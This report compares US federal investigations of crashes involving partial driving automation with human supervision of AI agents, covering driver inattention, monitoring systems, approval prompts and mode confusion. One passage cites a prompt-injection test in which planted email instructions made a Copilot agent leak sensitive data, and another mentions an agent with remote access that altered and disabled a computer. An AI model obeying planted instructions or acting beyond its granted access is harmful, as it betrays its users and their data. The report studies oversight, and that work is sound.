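# What Driver-Assistance Crash Investigations Teach About Classifying and Overseeing AI Agents

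## Partial driving automation, its investigators, and AI agents

Partial driving automation steers a car and controls its speed while a human driver watches the road and stays ready to take over at any moment. Engineers call it Level 2, after its place on a six-step scale, and carmakers sell it under names such as Autopilot (Tesla) and BlueCruise (Ford). Since 2016, two US federal agencies, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), have investigated crashes in which drivers were using such systems. Their published findings describe, sometimes second by second, what the car and its driver did.

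An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools such as a browser, a code editor or an email account. A person often checks some of what it does, much as a driver supervises a partially automated car. Vehicle engineers and regulators developed a scale of autonomy levels and a duty to report crashes, and both are obvious candidates for use with agents. Whether they would work depends on how closely failures involving agents resemble those involving cars, and judging that requires some knowledge of the cars.

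### What a Level 2 system does and what it leaves to the driver

BlueCruise combines two simpler functions, adaptive cruise control and lane centering. Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver chooses, slows the car to keep its distance behind slower traffic, and speeds up again when the way is clear. Lane centering steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. With both running, the driver can go for miles without touching a pedal or, in some places, the wheel. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes the driver's remaining tasks as constantly supervising the surroundings, responding to objects and events, and taking over when the automation fails.

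The system has two modes. On certain mapped highways, at up to 80 mph, drivers may take their hands off the wheel while a camera on the steering column tracks their gaze. On other roads, they must keep their hands on the wheel. Drivers have the same legal and practical responsibility in both modes, and Ford tells owners in its manual: "You are responsible for keeping your eyes on the road at all times."

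The division of tasks between the car and the driver can be hard to see. Ford programmed the cruise control of its 2022 Mustang Mach-E not to slow for stationary vehicles, meaning those the sensors have never registered as moving, when the car is going faster than 65 mph. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or an overpass for a stopped car, and Ford judged that braking unnecessarily in fast traffic was also dangerous. That choice is defensible, but it leaves the driver to spot a stopped car at ordinary highway speeds. Automatic emergency braking is a separate system and might still act, but Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect such systems to react with enough confidence to a stationary car at high speed in the dark. The manual warned that the cruise control was not a crash-avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph cutoff.

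### The six levels

SAE International, an engineering standards body, first issued the scale in 2014 as J3016. The current edition is *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and NHTSA uses its vocabulary in all agency publications and regulatory actions. The rest of this report relies on two of its terms.

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its maker designed it to work in, including type of road, speed, weather, light, and sometimes geographic area. The NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, on a 2019 crash in Delray Beach, Florida, reports that Tesla's manual described Autopilot as a system for limited-access highways with clear lane markings and no cross traffic.

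Following J3016, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, defines object and event detection and response as detecting, recognizing and classifying objects and events, preparing to respond, and then responding suitably. A Level 2 system does some of this, as when the Mach-E brakes for a slower car ahead. But the driver has to handle whatever the system misses, without being told that it has missed anything.

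The duties in the table follow the summary by Fernández Llorca (2021), in *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles*.

| Level | Name | What the system does | The driver's duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | No sustained driving | Do all the driving |
| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers or controls speed, one at a time | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed together | Do the rest and supervise the system throughout |
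| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving within its design domain | Stay receptive and take over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does all the driving within its design domain and can bring the car to a minimal-risk state unaided | None while the system is driving |
| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Does all the driving, in all conditions | None while the system is driving |

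"All the driving" doesn't include choosing the destination, which the human does at every level. The driver's role changes most between Levels 2 and 3. According to Fernández Llorca, a Level 2 system assists the driver, while at Level 3 the driver ends up assisting the system.

A level describes whichever feature is running, although people often speak of "a Level 2 car". A Mach-E is at Level 1 when only cruise control is on and at Level 2 when lane centering is on as well. Emergency braking has no level because it acts only for a moment, and J3016 covers only sustained driving.

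A level also assigns a role without measuring whether anyone fills it. SAE International gives the example of a driver who ignores the road with cruise control on but still has the role of driver "even while s/he is neglecting it". Calling a system Level 2 is therefore no evidence that the driver is watching the road as required. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* (Kim, Novakazi and colleagues, 2026) covers the scale's history and the many other criticisms of it.

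### Who investigates

The NTSB investigates transport accidents, determines their probable cause and recommends ways to prevent future ones. It does not assign fault or blame. Its regulations call its investigations fact-finding proceedings with "no adverse parties", and federal law keeps its accident reports out of civil suits for damages. These rules presumably make it easier for companies to hand over data, and the agency does receive a lot of it. After the Delray Beach crash, Tesla supplied vehicle logs, a 26-page report from the car's event recorder and video from the seconds before impact.

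The NTSB cannot make anyone act on its recommendations. After its first Autopilot investigation, of a 2016 crash near Williston, Florida, it asked six manufacturers to limit their systems to the conditions they were designed for and to better detect whether drivers were engaged. Five sent replies that the agency found acceptable, but Tesla had not officially replied by January 2020. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to develop a way of verifying that manufacturers had such limits in place. NHTSA answered that it had "no current plans" to do so, which the NTSB classified as an unacceptable response. The NTSB later applied about as much pressure as it can, by publicly listing NHTSA's failure to develop such a method as a contributing factor in the Delray Beach crash, which was much like the Williston one.

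NHTSA, the regulator, writes vehicle safety standards, and its Office of Defects Investigation looks for defects that create an unreasonable safety risk. A case usually starts with a preliminary evaluation of whether there may be a defect. If the evidence suggests a real and significant problem, the office upgrades the case to an engineering analysis, which it must do before the agency can seek a recall (Chakraborty, 2026, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*). If NHTSA finds a safety defect, it can order the manufacturer to recall the vehicles and fix them.

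NHTSA can also demand extensive documents. Its July 2026 letter required Tesla to provide monthly mileage for each driving mode, data on every relevant crash in which the system was on at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash, and all internal communications about a company document titled "Radar Saves Us".

The two agencies often work on the same events. NHTSA opened a defect investigation in June 2016 because of the Williston crash. The NTSB learned of the crash from that investigation, according to its summary page, *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems*, and then began its own inquiry. The NTSB was trying to find out why this car hit this truck, while NHTSA was trying to find out whether something was wrong with every car of the type.

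### The public record

Six NTSB crash investigations and three NHTSA defect cases make up the core of the record. All six of the NTSB's probable-cause statements name overreliance, which means depending on automation beyond what it can do and so failing to monitor it. The NTSB varied more in how much it attributed to the automation itself. At Williston, it treated Autopilot's design as a contributing factor. For the 2018 collision with a parked fire truck in Culver City, the NTSB's *Car with automated vehicle controls crashes into fire truck* included the design in the probable cause. The probable-cause statement for Mountain View begins with Autopilot steering the car into the gore area, the paved wedge between a highway and an exit. The role of overreliance is hardest to judge in the Philadelphia crash, because the driver was also impaired by alcohol and going about 27 mph over the limit.

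NHTSA's Autopilot investigation has the largest body of evidence. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which Autopilot use was initially alleged. The agency set aside 377 because another vehicle was at fault, because Autopilot was not fully engaged or had nothing to do with the crash, or because there was too little data. Most of the rest fell into three types: 211 cars struck something in their path, 145 lost traction, and in 111 the driver appeared to have unintentionally switched off the steering function while the cruise control kept running.

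Tesla filed a recall covering 2,031,220 vehicles in December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) counts 2,007,492 of them, about 99%, as remedied, which means only that they received the fix. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a further inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites crashes after the remedy and the agency's preliminary tests.

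The other two defect cases concern Full Self-Driving, a Tesla system that also works on city streets and at intersections. Despite the name, Tesla classes it as Level 2. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers glare, fog and airborne dust. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes, and whether drivers had enough warning to step in.

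| Case | Investigator | System | Harm | Finding or status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 7, 2016 | NTSB | Autopilot | 1 death | Truck driver failed to yield; car driver inattentive through overreliance |
| Culver City, California, January 22, 2018 | NTSB | Autopilot | No reported injuries | Inattention and overreliance; a design that let the driver disengage |
| Mountain View, California, March 23, 2018 | NTSB | Autopilot | 1 death | Autopilot steered out of the lane; driver distracted, likely by a phone game |
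| Delray Beach, Florida, March 1, 2019 | NTSB | Autopilot | 1 death | Truck driver failed to yield; car driver inattentive through overreliance |
| San Antonio, Texas, February 24, 2024 | NTSB | BlueCruise | 1 death | Driver distracted, likely by the navigation system, through overreliance |
| Philadelphia, Pennsylvania, March 3, 2024 | NTSB | BlueCruise | 2 deaths | Driver impaired by alcohol and distracted, likely by a phone; overreliance and misuse |
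| Autopilot defect investigation, 2021 to 2024 | NHTSA | Autopilot | 14 deaths in the 211 frontal crashes | Safety defect; recall in December 2023 |
| Reduced visibility, opened October 17, 2024 | NHTSA | Full Self-Driving | 9 crashes, 1 death | Engineering analysis since March 2026 |
| Traffic violations, opened October 7, 2025 | NHTSA | Full Self-Driving | 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries | Opened as a preliminary evaluation |

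An agency had some reason to investigate each of these cases, so they are useful for learning how supervision fails but are poor evidence of how often it does. Calculating a rate would require a reliable count of crashes and the number of miles people drove with each system on.

### What an AI agent does

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) defines agents as AI systems that accomplish tasks by autonomously interacting with the world. Many consist of a language model, tools, and scaffolding, which is ordinary code that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns their results. Many agents also have a permission setting that determines which actions need a human's approval first.

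Suppose an office manager uses an agent that has access to the company's mailbox and its accounts. The permission setting lets the agent read anything, but it needs approval to send a message. A small task might run like this:

1. The manager types in a goal: find the latest invoice from the cleaning company and tell them when we will pay it.
2. The model produces a plan, which is to search the mailbox, open the invoice, look up the payment date in the accounts, and write a reply.
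3. The model issues a tool call, a structured request to search the mailbox for that sender. The scaffolding runs the search and returns the results. Two more calls open the invoice and look up the date. All three only read data, so nobody has to approve them.
4. The next call would send an email. The scaffolding holds it and shows the manager the recipient and the draft, which the manager can approve, change or reject.
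5. The manager approves, the mail program sends the message, and a confirmation goes back to the model, which reports that the task is done. Had the tool returned an error, the model would have had to try something else.

Step 4 has no counterpart in a Level 2 car. BlueCruise does not ask before it brakes, and at 70 mph there is hardly time to wait for an answer, so the driver supervises by watching and stepping in. An email can wait for approval, but the manager who approves it sees only the draft. If the agent opened last year's invoice at step 3, the draft will look plausible but have the wrong date, and the manager will catch the mistake only by checking the work behind it. If the manager gets tired of the prompts and lets the agent send mail freely, step 4 disappears, and the manager, much like the Level 2 driver, is responsible for a machine that acts without asking first.

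Reading can also be risky, because text that the agent retrieves may contain instructions planted by an attacker. This is called prompt injection. Ezell and colleagues cite a test in which security researchers put malicious instructions in an email and got Microsoft's 365 Copilot agent to reveal sensitive information without the user's knowledge.

AI agents are worth comparing with partially automated cars because both do routine work while a person remains answerable for the result, and because investigators have examined the cars far more closely. Ezell and colleagues point out that existing databases of AI incidents draw largely on public information and usually lack the internal records that would show why an agent went wrong. But the differences between cars and agents are large. A Level 2 car does one job, whereas the same agent may answer mail, buy supplies and edit software, so it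 is much harder to list in advance the conditions an agent can handle. Car crashes injure and kill people, and they are usually obvious at once. The harms from agents are more varied, and some could go unnoticed for a long time. They include leaked private data, unauthorized purchases and, in one case, a computer made unusable by an agent that had remote access and altered the system. A driver also supervises one car from inside it and has a strong personal reason to pay attention, while someone at a desk can start a dozen agents and leave them unattended.

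## Why human supervisors stop watching

The two BlueCruise crashes are the best documented cases of inattention in the record, because a camera in each car tracked the driver's eyes and the car stored the last five seconds of that data. For most of the earlier Autopilot crashes, investigators had to rely on records of when the driver's hands moved the wheel.

### San Antonio

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a man was driving his Ford home to Houston on Interstate 10 with BlueCruise in hands-free mode, following directions on the center screen to a charging station. A Honda CR-V had stopped in his lane. The NTSB could not establish why, though the Honda's driver had a blood alcohol level nearly four times the Texas legal limit. The highway was straight and lit, traffic was sparse, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. Another driver had just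 changed lanes in time to avoid it. Neither the Ford's driver nor the car braked or steered away, and the Ford struck the Honda at 74.7 mph, killing the Honda's driver.

In the last five seconds, the driver looked at the center screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1 seconds. After each look, the driver glanced back at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, or one second in total. Each look at the screen was within the 2 seconds that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices allow, but the glances at the road were too short to be useful.

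What people see in a fraction of a second depends heavily on what they expect. The NTSB cites experiments by Wolfe and others (2019), in which people spotted hazards in road videos lasting less than half a second, but half the videos contained a hazard. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of the scenes, people given a brief look missed 57% of the hazards, even though they were sudden and obvious. A driver on a quiet highway at night is much closer to the second situation, where hazards are rare.

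The car warned this driver twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away from the road for at least 5 seconds. The NTSB calculated that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. Yet throughout the final 5 seconds the monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence, and gave no alert. He later told Ford that he was "definitely paying attention to the road", and may well have believed it.

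In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB attributed the driver's distraction to overreliance on BlueCruise and listed the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. He had bought the car new, had driven it more than 11,000 miles, and understood what BlueCruise could and could not do, so inexperience was not a factor. The NTSB thinks experience can make matters worse. A driver who has watched the car handle hundreds of miles of straight, quiet highway learns that it doesn't need help there, which is true unless something has stopped in the lane.

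### A timer that a glance could reset

Ford's driver monitoring system used a camera to time how long the driver looked away from the windshield. After 5 unbroken seconds, it showed a warning on the instrument panel and sounded a chime, though the chime came 3 seconds later if the driver was looking at the instrument panel. If the driver still didn't look up, the car added a continuous sound and an alert the driver could feel, and eventually braked to about 6 mph or to a complete stop. This is a reasonable response to a driver who keeps looking away, but the count went back to zero as soon as the camera registered a look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds.

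Suppose a driver repeatedly looks at a screen for 4.5 seconds and then at the road for 0.3 seconds. The driver is looking away about 94% of the time (4.5 of every 4.8 seconds) but never triggers the 5-second alert. At 75 mph, the car travels nearly 500 feet during each look at the screen.

The European New Car Assessment Programme, which rates new cars for safety, has stricter requirements for its top rating. The monitor must alert the driver when a look away lasts longer than 3 seconds, so it would catch the invented driver on the first cycle. It must also add up shorter looks and count 10 seconds away from the road within a 30-second period as distraction. Only a 2-second look at the road resets the total. The San Antonio driver's last three looks at the screen were too short to trigger the 3-second rule, but the cumulative rule would have caught him unless he looked at the road for 2 full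 seconds at some point before the camera's stored data begin.

It's less clear that another alert would have saved anyone. The driver had two alerts in half a minute, and a few seconds after the second he was looking at the screen again. An alert can make a driver look up, but he also has to keep looking long enough to notice that the car ahead isn't moving.

### Philadelphia

The second crash happened eight days later, at 3:16 a.m. on March 3, on Interstate 95. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. A 23-year-old woman using hands-free BlueCruise hit the Elantra at 72.4 mph, far above the limit for that stretch. The crash killed the Prius driver, who was standing in the road, and the Elantra driver, who was getting out of his car. Again, neither the BlueCruise user nor her car braked or steered.

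The camera system recorded this driver's gaze on the windshield for all of the last five seconds before impact and rated her attentive with high confidence. But it also saved one photograph, taken 2 seconds before impact, that shows her left hand holding a dark rectangular object at about the top of the steering wheel.

To test how the system would classify this, NTSB investigators put another driver in the same model of car, matched the seat, wheel and arm positions to the photograph, and had him look at a phone held at the top of the wheel, first upright and then sideways. Each time, the system recorded that he was looking at the windshield. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. The driver's eyes also point in much the same direction whether he is looking at the phone or the road.

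The NTSB concluded that the driver was likely using her phone in a way that avoided alerts, though the car had given her an alert 26 seconds before the crash. The evidence of phone use is weaker than in San Antonio, because investigators could not examine what was on the phone and her records show no call or text at the time. She was also drunk, with a blood alcohol level the agency estimated at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, against a Pennsylvania standard of 0.08. The agency's probable cause lists impairment from alcohol, possibly worsened by cannabis, before distraction, overreliance and misuse. The car's monitor could not distinguish her from a sober driver watching the road, although even a perfect monitor might not have made her a competent supervisor.

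### What the NTSB wants monitors to do

After these crashes, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a better driver monitor in every new car capable of Level 2 driving. The monitor should warn about short glances away that add up over time, tell whether a driver is looking at the road or at an object held in front of it, and space its alerts to minimize the time drivers spend looking away. The NTSB asked Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles.

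The National Transportation Safety Board had been asking for something similar for years. In 2020, after investigating the Mountain View crash, it asked NHTSA and SAE International to work together on performance standards for driver monitors. SAE International never replied. NHTSA continued its research and said in 2025 that it had the expertise to write standards alone, but it has not issued any. The European Union has required distraction warning systems in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026.

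The NTSB also argues that designing the automation to give drivers something to do is a stronger way to keep them involved than monitoring them. It cites Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), who found that when a car shares the steering with its driver, it holds the center of the lane less exactly but the driver stays more engaged. NHTSA found that Autopilot, by contrast, resisted drivers who tried to steer and then switched off its own steering, whereas the competing systems NHTSA tested let drivers steer for a moment and then resumed. Carmakers therefore face a tradeoff, because a system that drives more smoothly can be harder to supervise. Reagan and others (2025), also cited by the NTSB, found that drivers did considerably more things unrelated to driving with newer systems that steered for longer stretches than with older ones from the same manufacturer.

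### Hands on the wheel

Older versions of Autopilot measured torque, the slight turning force a hand puts on the steering wheel, as a sign that the driver was engaged. They did not track the driver's eyes.

The NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) describes a crash in Culver City, California, on the morning of January 22, 2018. A Tesla Model S was following another vehicle in a freeway carpool lane, where a fire truck was stopped across the lane with its emergency lights on. The vehicle in front changed lanes 3 to 4 seconds before the crash. No longer detecting anything ahead, the Tesla sped up from about 21 mph toward the 80 mph its driver had set. It detected the truck and sounded a warning half a second before hitting it at 31 mph. The driver, who said he had been having coffee and a bagel, never saw the truck.

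Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes of that trip and had detected the driver's hands for 78 seconds, or about 4% of the time. That nearly met the system's requirements. On a highway above 45 mph, the system waited 3 minutes before its first warning if the Tesla was following another vehicle and 2 minutes if it was not. Between 8 and 25 mph, it waited 10 minutes. Any torque on the steering wheel cancelled the warnings and restarted the timer. In the last 14 minutes, the driver got four visual warnings and one audible one, responded to them, and let go again. For the final 3 minutes and 41 seconds, the system detected no hands and gave no warning.

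Torque was an unreliable measure of engagement. The driver said he had been touching the wheel with his hand resting on his knee. If so, the sensor mostly missed it, yet it would have passed a driver who tugged at the wheel every two minutes while reading. The NTSB had already concluded after the Williston crash that torque was a poor sign of engagement, because driving is a visual task and people can hold a wheel without looking at the road. In its Culver City investigation, the agency went further and named Autopilot's design as part of the probable cause.

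NHTSA found the same failure in a much larger set of crashes. It studied in detail 143 of the 211 Autopilot crashes in which a car struck something in its path. For 109 of those 143, it could work out how long the hazard would have been visible to an attentive driver.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
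| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least 5 seconds to react. In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens that the NTSB cites, drivers who had just looked up from a display took only about 1.5 to 2 seconds on average to respond to a hazard. NHTSA could also establish what the driver did in 135 crashes. In 82% of these, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered less than a second before impact or not at all.

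These drivers had met Tesla's criteria for engagement, so the agency considered the problem a defect in the car as well as a failing of its drivers. In its view, Tesla had paired a weak check on the driver with a system that could operate in a very wide range of conditions.

### A paid supervisor

Trained professionals can stop watching too. In March 2018, Uber was testing a prototype automated driving system on a modified Volvo in Tempe, Arizona. The prototype did all the driving, and Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over when it failed. She had completed a three-week training program, and Uber's test cars had driven her route about 50,000 times.

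At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, a woman was walking a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each change erased the history it needed to predict her path. It recognized an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. By design, it then delayed braking for a second and relied on the operator to act. The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph and killed her.

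The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB reviewed video from inside the car and found that she had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down toward the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. She last looked down 6 seconds before the crash and looked up again about 1 second before it. The agency concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the woman or at least slow down.

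The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's ineffective oversight of its operators as a contributing factor. Uber had originally put two operators in each car but later removed the second. It could have reviewed the video of its operators at any time but rarely did. After the crash, it brought back the second operator and began monitoring attention in real time.

About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the same operator that it was disengaging, and she took control within 3 seconds. She could respond to an alert, but she did not keep watching without one. A single takeover is weak evidence, but it fits older research on monitoring. Metzger and Parasuraman (2001) found that air traffic controllers were worse at detecting conflicts between aircraft when monitoring passively than when controlling the traffic themselves, and the difference was larger in heavy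 traffic.

### What crashes cannot show

These drivers all crashed, so they are a poor guide to other drivers. A driver who looks up in time and brakes usually leaves no record with NHTSA. The sample therefore overrepresents drivers who brake late, and the 82% figure doesn't show that most people using Autopilot are inattentive. The crashes also don't show what the same drivers would have done without automation, since people hit stopped vehicles when driving manually too.

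Studies of ordinary driving avoid part of this problem. The NTSB cites several in which drivers handled phones and other devices more, or looked away from the road for longer, when a Level 2 system was on than when they drove manually. Some of that could be sensible, since drivers may save their distractions for easy stretches of road. But in *Opening Remarks on the Fatal Crashes* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy described joint research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that found drivers learned the sequence of a system's warnings over time and fitted other activities into the gaps. Homendy uses adaptive cruise control in her own Subaru but leaves the lane centering off because, she said, "I know my own limitations: I will get distracted."

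None of this shows whether crashes increase overall. Cicchino (2024), working for the same institute, compared Nissan and BMW models that had Level 2 systems with the same or similar models that had only crash-avoidance features, such as emergency braking. After adjusting for other differences, such as headlight quality, the institute found no lower crash rate in the cars with Level 2 and concluded that the systems are mainly a convenience. But it had earlier found that forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking together cut rear-end crashes by half. Those features act when the driver has failed to, and the driver doesn't need to supervise them.

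The Level 2 result is limited because the cars dated from 2013 to 2019, came from two manufacturers, and had systems that their owners may seldom have switched on. It also doesn't show that supervision works badly, since steady automated steering might prevent about as many crashes as inattention causes, or neither effect might be large enough to detect. But it does undercut the claim that adding a human supervisor to a capable machine has already made driving safer.

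### What an approval click proves

An agent that stops to ask permission before sending an email has an advantage over every car described here, because the supervisor doesn't have to notice unaided that something needs attention. If the Tempe operator is any guide, people respond to requests far more reliably than they keep watch, so they should at least answer prompts.

Supervisors can respond to a prompt without paying attention to the task. Tesla wanted to know whether a driver would react to a stopped fire truck, but it measured whether a hand was moving the wheel. Similarly, a click on "approve" shows only that someone was at the keyboard and wanted the task to continue. An office manager who approves an agent's draft email about a cleaning company's invoice may have checked the payment date, or may have clicked because the last forty drafts were fine.

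Besides the click, software can record how long the prompt was on the screen and whether the manager opened the invoice before approving. That would be an improvement, much as Ford's camera improved on measuring steering-wheel torque, but it still wouldn't show whether the person noticed what was in front of them. In the Philadelphia crash, the driver's eyes were pointing the right way. Similarly, the manager could open last year's invoice, look straight at it, and not notice the year.

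For the same reason, the approval rate is a poor measure of how carefully people review. Suppose an agent asks for approval 1,000 times and 20 of the actions are wrong. A perfect reviewer rejects those 20 and approves 98%. A careless reviewer who rejects 20 requests at random has the same approval rate but catches, on average, fewer than one of the errors. Interruptions are just as ambiguous, because a user who often stops an agent may be watching closely or may have a bad agent. The share of work that people let agents do without prompts is easier to interpret, because it measures how much supervision has turned back into watching, which the drivers did badly.

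A better check would measure whether reviewers stop actions that ought to be stopped, rather than whether they show signs of attention. An employer could occasionally insert a request it knows is wrong, such as an email addressed to the wrong customer, set the software to never send it, and count how often the reviewer rejects it. But the experiments with road videos suggest that people find hazards much more easily when hazards are common, so frequent tests would make reviewers more alert and inflate their scores. Rare tests would be more realistic but slow. Someone who handles 50 approvals a day, with one planted error in every 100, would need 60 working days to face 30 planted errors. An employer might reasonably prefer frequent tests anyway, for the extra alertness.

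None of the evidence above comes from people supervising agents. It gives good reason to expect that supervisors will approve an agent's work without reading it, particularly when the agent is nearly always right, but it doesn't show how often this happens. Drivers and reviewers also differ in ways that could matter. A reviewer has a text to read and as much time as they want, while the San Antonio driver had to spot one dark shape on a road at night.

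Supervisors run out of time when there is too much to read. In "Rewriting Bun in Rust" (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how one engineer, supervising Anthropic's model Claude, moved Bun, a software project of about 535,000 lines, from one programming language to another in 11 days. That is nearly 49,000 lines of original code a day. An engineer reading all of it for ten hours a day would have to get through more than 80 lines a minute without a pause. At that scale, a supervisor has to do something other than read each change, such as run tests and look closely at whatever fails. This approach suits a translation because the old program still exists and the engineer can compare the new one's behavior with it. Many tasks people give agents, such as answering an email about an invoice, have no original to compare against.

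### Pausing, and checking afterwards

The comparison with cars seems too gloomy for agent work that can be checked before it is used, because the check removes most of the problem of inattentive supervisors. In the San Antonio crash, even an attentive driver had about 12 seconds to react, whereas an agent can wait all weekend for an answer. Its work can also leave a record that someone else can read slowly later, and many mistakes can be undone. If an agent edits a copy of a program that nobody is using yet, it hardly matters whether its supervisor was paying attention at the time, provided that someone checks the result before it goes into use.

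It works less well when an action takes effect at once. Nobody can recall a leaked customer list. A pause before such actions helps, but the permission setting has to identify them in advance, and it sorts actions by type, not by whether they are mistaken. The manager's agent pauses before every email, good or bad, but not when it opens the wrong invoice, because it hasn't detected the mistake. The Uber prototype had a similar limitation. It sounded an alert when it began to slow down, 0.2 seconds before impact, after wrongly predicting the woman's path for most of the previous five seconds.

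Checking afterwards also works only if somebody does it. Uber filmed its operators and could review the recordings, and anyone who watched them would have noticed the operator's habit of looking down. An organization that keeps complete logs of its agents but never reads them can miss equally obvious problems.

Limits that work even when no one is paying attention are a useful addition to human supervision. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during tests, partly because its radar and the radar in Uber's driving system could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the Tempe crash with the braking on, assuming ideal sensors, and the car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three. Equivalent limits for an AI agent can be simple, such as a spending cap or an account that cannot delete files.

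A company can also use later review to measure how well a manager supervises an agent, without planting any errors. No one could do this for the San Antonio driver. If a colleague who had no part in the work rechecks a random sample of the actions the manager approved, any mistakes the colleague finds are ones the manager missed. A company could start with a few dozen emails a month.

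## Mode confusion: not knowing what the system is doing

A driver who is watching the road can still be wrong about what the car is doing. Mode confusion is a user's false belief about which functions the automation is performing. For example, a driver might think the car is steering itself when it is only holding its speed.

Researchers first studied the problem in airline cockpits. In 1992, an Airbus A320 descending toward Strasbourg hit a mountain, and 87 people died. French investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute. But the autopilot was in a mode where the same knob set the rate of descent, and the plane came down at 3,300 feet a minute. *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (Sarter and Woods, 1995) argued that such errors become more likely as automation gains more modes and begins to change modes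 without a direct command, because pilots then have to keep track of changes they did not make.

### The accidental override

Tesla's Autopilot combined cruise control with Autosteer, its lane-centering function. If the driver turned the wheel with enough force, Autosteer switched off and the cruise control stayed on. This was a normal Level 1 arrangement for a driver who wanted to steer, but a driver who switched Autosteer off by accident was left in a car traveling at highway speed with nobody steering.

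NHTSA found an apparently accidental override in 111 crashes, 55 from its detailed review of 446 crashes and 56 from a less detailed review of 510 later reports. In 43 of the 55, the car crashed less than 5 seconds after the override. These crashes were much less severe than those in which a Tesla hit something in its path. None of the 111 was fatal, and the 55 caused one known injury.

Simple arithmetic shows why the time was so short. Suppose a 6-foot-wide car is going 65 mph in the middle of a 12-foot lane, with a 10-foot shoulder and then a barrier on its right.

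- **0 seconds.** The driver pushes the wheel too hard, perhaps while reaching for something or answering a reminder to keep hands on the wheel. The car now points 2 degrees to the right. Autosteer cancels, but the cruise control holds 65 mph.
- **1 second.** The right-hand tires reach the edge of the lane.
- **1 to 4 seconds.** The car crosses the shoulder, moving sideways at a little over 3 feet per second. It doesn't slow down, so a driver who is looking elsewhere may feel nothing unusual.
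- **4 seconds.** The car hits the barrier, about 370 feet from where the driver pushed the wheel.

Tesla told owners in its 2018 Model 3 manual that cruise control would remain active after they steered manually. When Autosteer canceled, the car sounded chimes and the Autosteer icon turned gray or disappeared. Drivers still crashed, which suggests that a chime and an icon are weak protection when the car keeps moving much as it did before.

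NHTSA attributed these crashes to driver disengagement combined with Autopilot's design, so inattention is part of the explanation here too. But these drivers had lost the one function that would have kept an inattentive driver in the lane. They apparently didn't know it, though a data log can't show what a driver believed.

The competing systems NHTSA tested automatically resume lane centering after the driver steers, and BlueCruise's hands-free mode stays on throughout as long as the car remains in its lane. With these designs, a driver who hasn't noticed the override soon has the steering help they thought they had all along. A driver could instead fail to notice that the steering help has resumed, but then both the driver and the car are steering, which is safer than neither steering. NHTSA compared designs rather than crash rates, and most of the other manufacturers it asked relied mainly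 on customers to report crashes, so a lack of reported override crashes in their cars would prove little.

### An optional fix

*Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter from NHTSA to Tesla, lists "mode confusion" as the first of five problems that Tesla's December 2023 recall was meant to address. Tesla's fix was to add a setting that lets drivers turn on Autopilot with one pull of the control instead of two. When this setting is on, an accidental override also cancels the cruise control, so the car slows enough for the driver to feel that something has changed.

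The setting also gives the driver fewer modes to keep track of. According to Tesla's *Autosteer*, a chapter of the Model 3 owner's manual, drivers who want cruise control without Autosteer must choose the older two-press arrangement. Tesla may have kept both arrangements because some owners presumably like having cruise control by itself.

But Tesla left the new setting off in cars that were already on the road. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers found that they could change it while driving. The agency's preliminary analysis covered 20 crashes of cars with the recall software, and 5 of them (25%) involved accidental overrides. The share was almost the same before the recall, at 24% of crashes of the three main types (111 of 467).

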